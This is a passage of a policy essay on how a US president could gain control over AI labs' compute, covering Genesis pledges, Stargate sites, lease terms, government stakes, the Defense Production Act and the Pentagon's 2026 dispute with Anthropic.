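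Genesis brings competing labs into one government program. In October 2026, eleven companies promised it $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits, which pay for time on a company's computers. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits*, reports that Nvidia pledged $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million, and that Google and Anthropic also contributed. OpenAI's pledge is about 0.4% of its planned compute spending for the year. The labs can afford pledges of that size, and they gain government users who may later become paying customers.

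The government is also buying supercomputers and will decide what they run. The Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency announced two, called Mission and Vision, for its Los Alamos laboratory (NNSA, 2026). Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build them with chips from Nvidia, which also supplies OpenAI.

Any resources Genesis takes may come from other scientists. When Zhang asked Gil about reports that his office was diverting research money to the program, Gil disputed them.

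### Whether endorsement could become direction

Trump already has several ways to ask for more control over AI compute. They vary a great deal in what they could achieve.

#### Conditions in a federal lease

The Energy Department could require a developer on federal land to reserve some computing time for public research or meet a government security standard. It could also ask for the right to approve any new tenant. SB Energy accepted several conditions in Ohio, which shows that such bargaining works, and the department could have asked for computing time there as well.

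These terms would be harder to add now that SB Energy has its agreement and is building partly on private land. Savannah River would be a better place to start, because in July the government had only just chosen a company for lease negotiations there.

Conditions in a federal land lease apply only to the leased site. Most Stargate campuses are on private land, and a developer who finds the lease terms too strict can build on private land instead. Lease conditions could give the government some computing time, but they couldn't make AI labs merge.

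#### A government stake

In August 2025 the government agreed to buy about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants it had awarded the company but not yet paid out. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so the stake gave it a share of any profits but little control.

The same method would be hard to use on Stargate, because there is no federal grant to exchange for shares. The choice of company would also matter, because shares would give the government a vote either at OpenAI, which uses the compute, or at Oracle or SB Energy, which own or operate the sites.

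A "golden share" gives the government stronger control. The government received one in U.S. Steel in June 2025, and it lets the president veto certain decisions, such as moving jobs abroad. A golden share in OpenAI could let the president veto a large training run. But Trump got this power because Nippon Steel needed federal approval to buy U.S. Steel, and OpenAI needs no comparable approval to train a model in Texas.

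#### Priority and allocation orders

The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving a president control over private compute. Agencies routinely use its priority orders to get ahead of other customers for things a company already sells. Rozenshtein (2026) writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that presidents have hardly used its allocation power since the Korean War.

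Rozenshtein's distinction concerns Anthropic's models, but it is just as useful for compute. An order for Oracle's ordinary cloud service would be fairly easy to defend legally. An order to train a new kind of model would be easier to challenge, because under the usual rules a company may reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

An allocation order could go further. The power covers "facilities", which might well include data centers, so a president could try to assign Oracle's computers to a different lab without changing who owns them. This would actually pool computing resources, but it would also invite a lawsuit, because courts are skeptical when a government claims sweeping powers from vague wording. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably helps the government, but nobody knows how a judge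 would apply it to AI.

Trump has not used the act this way. In June 2026 he invoked it to increase weapon supplies after the war with Iran depleted them, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026). In September he argued that the act and other existing laws already let the government rein in AI. Phillips (2026) reported in *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* that experts responded that nobody had tested such tools on frontier models. The act was set to expire that December, so the new Congress may decide how much of this power he keeps.

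#### The pressure on Anthropic

The government came closest to directing a frontier lab in February 2026. Anthropic had sold its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, but Anthropic refused to drop its limits.

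On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, until that Friday to give way, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). His two threats, a supply-chain designation and an order under the Defense Production Act, are hard to reconcile, as Rozenshtein noted. The government would have to argue that a product is too risky to buy and also so essential that it must compel the maker to supply it.

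Other labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms, at least for unclassified work. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim objected to Hegseth's threat to Anthropic. Warren said that giving Trump and Hegseth "tools to extort American companies" was not why Congress had passed the act, in a statement quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

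Anthropic continued to refuse, and on the Friday Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, according to a New York Times report quoted by Currier (2026). The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a California court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional.

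The appeals court's reasoning could also matter to OpenAI, because its similar control over its models could count against it in a dispute with the Pentagon. But the government punished Anthropic by excluding it from federal business, not by pooling its compute. Anthropic lost federal customers, but its spending on compute continued to grow. By October the White House was announcing Anthropic's contribution to Genesis.

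For Stargate, the dispute shows how a president's support can turn into leverage. Trump can only threaten to withhold what a company still needs. The Abilene site is running and needs little more from him. The Ohio campus is waiting for federal permits and Japanese money for its power plant, and the Abu Dhabi site depends on export rules his administration can change. OpenAI's reliance on presidential help makes it easier to pressure than it was in January 2025.

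Even successful pressure would give Trump influence over only one lab. To create the project described in the scenarios, he would have to succeed with several labs at about the same time, and with the companies that own their computers.

### How others interpret Stargate

The New Atlantis described Stargate as a step toward Aschenbrenner's government project. The comparison is reasonable on size, and Ohio has since strengthened it, because the president now helps decide where a lab's electricity comes from. But Stargate's growth could also make a merger less likely, because OpenAI's landlords, lenders and suppliers have all made commitments on the assumption that it will remain independent. In an executive order, Trump compared a different program, Genesis, to the Manhattan Project. Genesis is small and pools mainly public computers.

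David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, came close to treating Stargate as ordinary business when he argued that competitors would replace any lab that failed. That view fits the Abilene site, which private companies chose, financed and began building before Trump was elected. It fits Ohio much less well, because ordinary developers can't expect a president to find $33.3 billion for their power plants.

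Others worry about favoritism. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a tool for subsidizing industries they like. He is not writing about Stargate, but the agreement with Japan gives the president similar discretion with fewer rules. Roll Call reports that money from the act has gone to energy projects with Republican support, which suggests that presidents can use this discretion along party lines.

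The evidence that Trump favors particular AI companies is mixed. SB Energy received federal land in a deal whose announcements mention no competition, and Anthropic lost federal business after refusing the Pentagon's terms. But NextEra's gas plants also won a place in the Japanese program, and eight American companies can send chips to the UAE without a license. Favoritism explains the Ohio campus better than it explains Stargate as a whole. Trump can also reward a company without controlling any compute or running its business.

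Bruce Schneier, the security expert who proposed nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if investors abandon them, worries more about private power. Aschenbrenner also distrusts unelected chief executives. Their worry fits the evidence on who decides, since state and local officials can regulate a campus's water, exhaust and power lines but have no say in which model OpenAI trains there.

Congress could give the public control over AI through legislation, without a merger or a president's orders. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI, so that they don't depend on a bargain between a defense secretary and a chief executive. Congress could also set rules for the largest training runs, for example by requiring every lab that uses more than a certain amount of compute to meet security standards. Such a law would give the public a say over OpenAI's computers in Texas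 and Ohio, and would apply equally to Google, Anthropic and any other lab that a president had never endorsed.
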